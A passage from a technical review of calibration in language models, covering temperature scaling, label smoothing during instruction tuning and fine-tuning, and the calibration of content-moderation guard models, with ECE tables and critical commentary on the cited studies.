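| Llama-2-7b-Chat, TruthfulQA | 50.7 | 49.2 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, MMLU | 14.1 | 9.3 | 13.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, TriviaQA | 27.2 | 26.9 | 32.0 | 25.4 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, TruthfulQA | 37.2 | 31.3 | 38.5 | 16.5 |

The separate temperatures had the lowest ECE in every row, but much of the gain came from the new loss. When Xie and colleagues trained the same layer with ordinary cross-entropy, the ECE of Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU was 22.6%. Cross-entropy with label smoothing gave 14.9%, and their own loss gave 12.5%. They did not report results for one shared temperature fitted with the new loss.

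The calibration data matter at least as much. For the same Llama model on MMLU, a temperature fitted on general text lowered the ECE only from 29.8% to 27.0%, whereas one that Shen and colleagues fitted on other exam subjects lowered it from 26.0% to 11.9%. The two teams used different prompts and averaged differently, but those differences probably don't explain so large a gap. A temperature that works for predicting the next word of a reply evidently may not work for choosing between four letters.

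Scaling-binning hardly helped and often made results worse. For Qwen on MMLU, it lowered the ECE but raised the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.324. This is weak evidence about binning in general, since the bins came from tokens in general replies. Bins fitted on labelled exam questions might do much better.

### Label smoothing in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model on instructions paired with good replies, using cross-entropy on each token of the reply. It often makes the model overconfident. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tested whether smoothing the targets prevents this. They tuned three models on three instruction datasets, without smoothing (α = 0) and with it (α = 0.1). The table shows the ECE on MMLU, in percent, for both settings.

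| Model | Alpaca | Tulu3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.4 → 9.4 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 7.1 → 1.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 11.3 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 3.8 → 1.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | 34.3 → 12.5 | 34.1 → 2.0 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

Smoothing also lowered the ECE in every comparison on two other question sets, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. One of those comparisons is doubtful, because the HellaSwag figures for Mistral and Gemma after tuning on Alpaca are identical. The table compares smoothing only against no correction, so it does not show whether a fitted temperature would have done as well.

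If the confidence comes from the option letters, the improvement is probably due to the penalty on the gap between the labelled logit and the average logit, which shrinks all the logits and therefore the differences between the letters' logits. The smoothed targets alone can't explain it. With 256,000 tokens and α = 0.1, each wrong token has a target of about 0.0000004, so a model that fitted the targets exactly would still give the labelled letter nearly all of the probability among the four.

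The benefit was smaller in small models with large vocabularies. It was clear for LLaMA3 with 8 billion parameters, weaker with 3 billion and weaker still with 1 billion. Huang and colleagues explain this with a limit on confidence. The model computes its logits from a vector of D numbers, where D is the hidden size. If each number and the final layer's weights are bounded, the length of the logit vector is at most R = ρ√D for some constant ρ. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the highest possible confidence is then approximately

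1 / (1 + (V − 1)e^(−R)).

With R = 12, this limit is 0.84 for a vocabulary of 32,000 but only 0.39 for 256,000. Doubling the hidden size raises R to 17 and the limit for the larger vocabulary to 0.99. A small model with a large vocabulary would therefore have less room to become overconfident, so smoothing, which can only remove overconfidence, may have less to correct.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. As it predicts, smoothing changed the original Gemma 2B less than LLaMA3.2-1B, which has the same hidden size but a smaller vocabulary. However, Gemma2-2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden size of only 2,304, and without smoothing it was the most miscalibrated model in the table. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a cap that Gemma 2 places on large logits. But by their formula, a cap should make overconfidence harder to reach, so the exception remains unexplained.

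Smoothing also takes a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. Fast implementations of cross-entropy avoid storing all the logits, but they often do not support smoothing. For 8,192 tokens of text and Gemma 2's vocabulary, a standard implementation with smoothing needed 28,000 MB of memory. Huang and colleagues wrote an implementation with smoothing that processes the logits in blocks and needs 1,164 MB.

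### Training on what the model can already answer

Fine-tuning data often repeat facts that the model learned in pretraining. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, show that these examples encourage overconfidence. They sorted science questions by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on six equal-sized mixtures of the two groups. Calibration was best when all the questions were new to the model and worsened as the share of familiar ones rose.

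With familiar questions, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising, whereas with new questions the two rose together. Guo and colleagues saw similar overfitting in image networks, but in a pretrained model confidence starts to outpace accuracy almost immediately.

Deleting a quarter of the familiar questions improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues instead apply label smoothing only to familiar examples, which they identify during training by their low NLL. They regularly reset the NLL threshold using labelled examples. The table gives the ECE of Llama3-8B, in percent, on five question-answering datasets.

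| Data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With temperature scaling | Selective smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.5 | 12.3 | 4.8 |
| Winogrande, small | 20.5 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| Winogrande, medium | 14.8 | 11.5 | 4.1 |
| BoolQ | 9.5 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

Selective smoothing kept accuracy at least as high as ordinary fine-tuning on all five. Smoothing every example reduced accuracy, apparently because it interfered with learning the new material. After training on OpenBookQA, selective smoothing still had the lowest ECE on a different subject, psychology, at 14.8%, compared with 21.3% for temperature scaling and 23.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

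However, temperature scaling seems to have performed worse here than it should. On data like the calibration set, some temperature should bring an overconfident model's average confidence close to its accuracy and remove most of its calibration error. The ECE of 9.9% on OpenBookQA after scaling suggests that Wang and colleagues fitted a temperature far from the best one, so the advantage of smoothing is probably smaller than the table shows.

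### Content-moderation models

Companies use moderation models, also called guard models, to block harmful requests to chatbots and harmful replies from them. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. Six judge both users' prompts and chatbots' responses, and the other three judge only responses.

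They fitted one temperature per model on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, many of which are safe but sound dangerous, and used that temperature on all the other datasets. The table gives the ECE in percent. The ranges show the lowest and highest uncorrected values among seven prompt datasets and four response datasets, and the arrows show the averages before and after scaling.

| Model | Prompts, range | Prompts, average | Responses, range | Responses, average |
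|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 9.0–68.1 | 28.5 → 26.3 | 14.2–29.1 | 22.7 → 19.4 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 12.2–34.7 | 22.9 → 22.2 | 12.8–29.9 | 23.2 → 20.5 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 7.6–33.4 | 16.1 → 16.1 | 11.1–32.3 | 24.0 → 22.0 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 8.0–50.5 | 22.7 → 22.8 | 18.1–30.9 | 26.1 → 24.2 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 8.2–59.4 | 22.0 → 21.7 | 15.2–25.6 | 19.4 → 18.9 |
| WildGuard | 4.4–33.8 | 14.4 → 14.0 | 12.8–23.3 | 18.8 → 18.3 |
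| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 15.1–52.5 | 28.0 → 26.2 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 13.1–25.6 | 17.8 → 14.6 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 7.7–17.7 | 11.4 → 14.5 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration a little on responses and hardly at all on prompts. On all four datasets, it worsened the calibration of MD-Judge, the best calibrated model on responses. MD-Judge was not clearly overconfident before scaling, so a temperature fitted on another kind of data could easily harm its calibration.

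The prompt averages can be misleading because they include XSTest itself, where the temperature naturally works best, and two datasets with only harmful prompts. Even a guard that is perfectly calibrated on ordinary traffic would show an error on those two. On the remaining four prompt datasets, scaling lowered the average ECE of four models by at most 1.4 percentage points and raised that of the two Aegis models by 1.2 and 1.5.

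Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the replies. On replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training, Llama-Guard had an ECE of 10.5% for Llama 2 and 49.4% for Solar. Chance inflates these figures because each chatbot supplied only 33 to 69 replies, but it can hardly explain so large a difference.

Fitting the temperature on a small labelled sample from the target dataset reduced calibration error more than fitting it on the larger XSTest set. With 100 examples from the training data of WildGuardMix, a moderation dataset, temperature scaling lowered Llama-Guard's ECE on WildGuardMix test prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the temperature fitted on XSTest lowered it to 26.0%. The WildGuardMix sample lowered Llama-Guard3's ECE from 20.5% to 16.4%.

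No single temperature can correct all of the remaining error. Llama-Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix test set and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the safe ones. Given the numbers of harmful and safe prompts in the set, about 67% of its "safe" verdicts and 93% of its "unsafe" verdicts were right. A temperature that lowers confidence in the "safe" verdicts also lowers it in the "unsafe" ones.

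Liu and colleagues also tested contextual calibration, which shifts the balance between the two verdicts and needs no labels. It divides each verdict's probability by the probability the model gives that verdict for a blank input, then rescales the two results so they add to one. On prompts, it had a lower average ECE than temperature scaling for four of the six models.

Contextual calibration raised WildGuard's average ECE on prompts from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the correction lowers a "safe" probability of 99% to 33%. This almost eliminated the ECE on the two datasets with only harmful prompts, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe. Contextual calibration also raised the average ECE on responses for seven of the nine models.

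Gupta and Ramdas proposed binning by predicted class, which could correct "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately. With one bin per verdict and 100 labelled prompts like those in WildGuardMix, the estimates of Llama-Guard's accuracy would have standard errors of about 0.05 for one verdict and 0.06 for the other. Liu and colleagues did not test binning, and they left changes to the training loss, such as focal loss, for later work.
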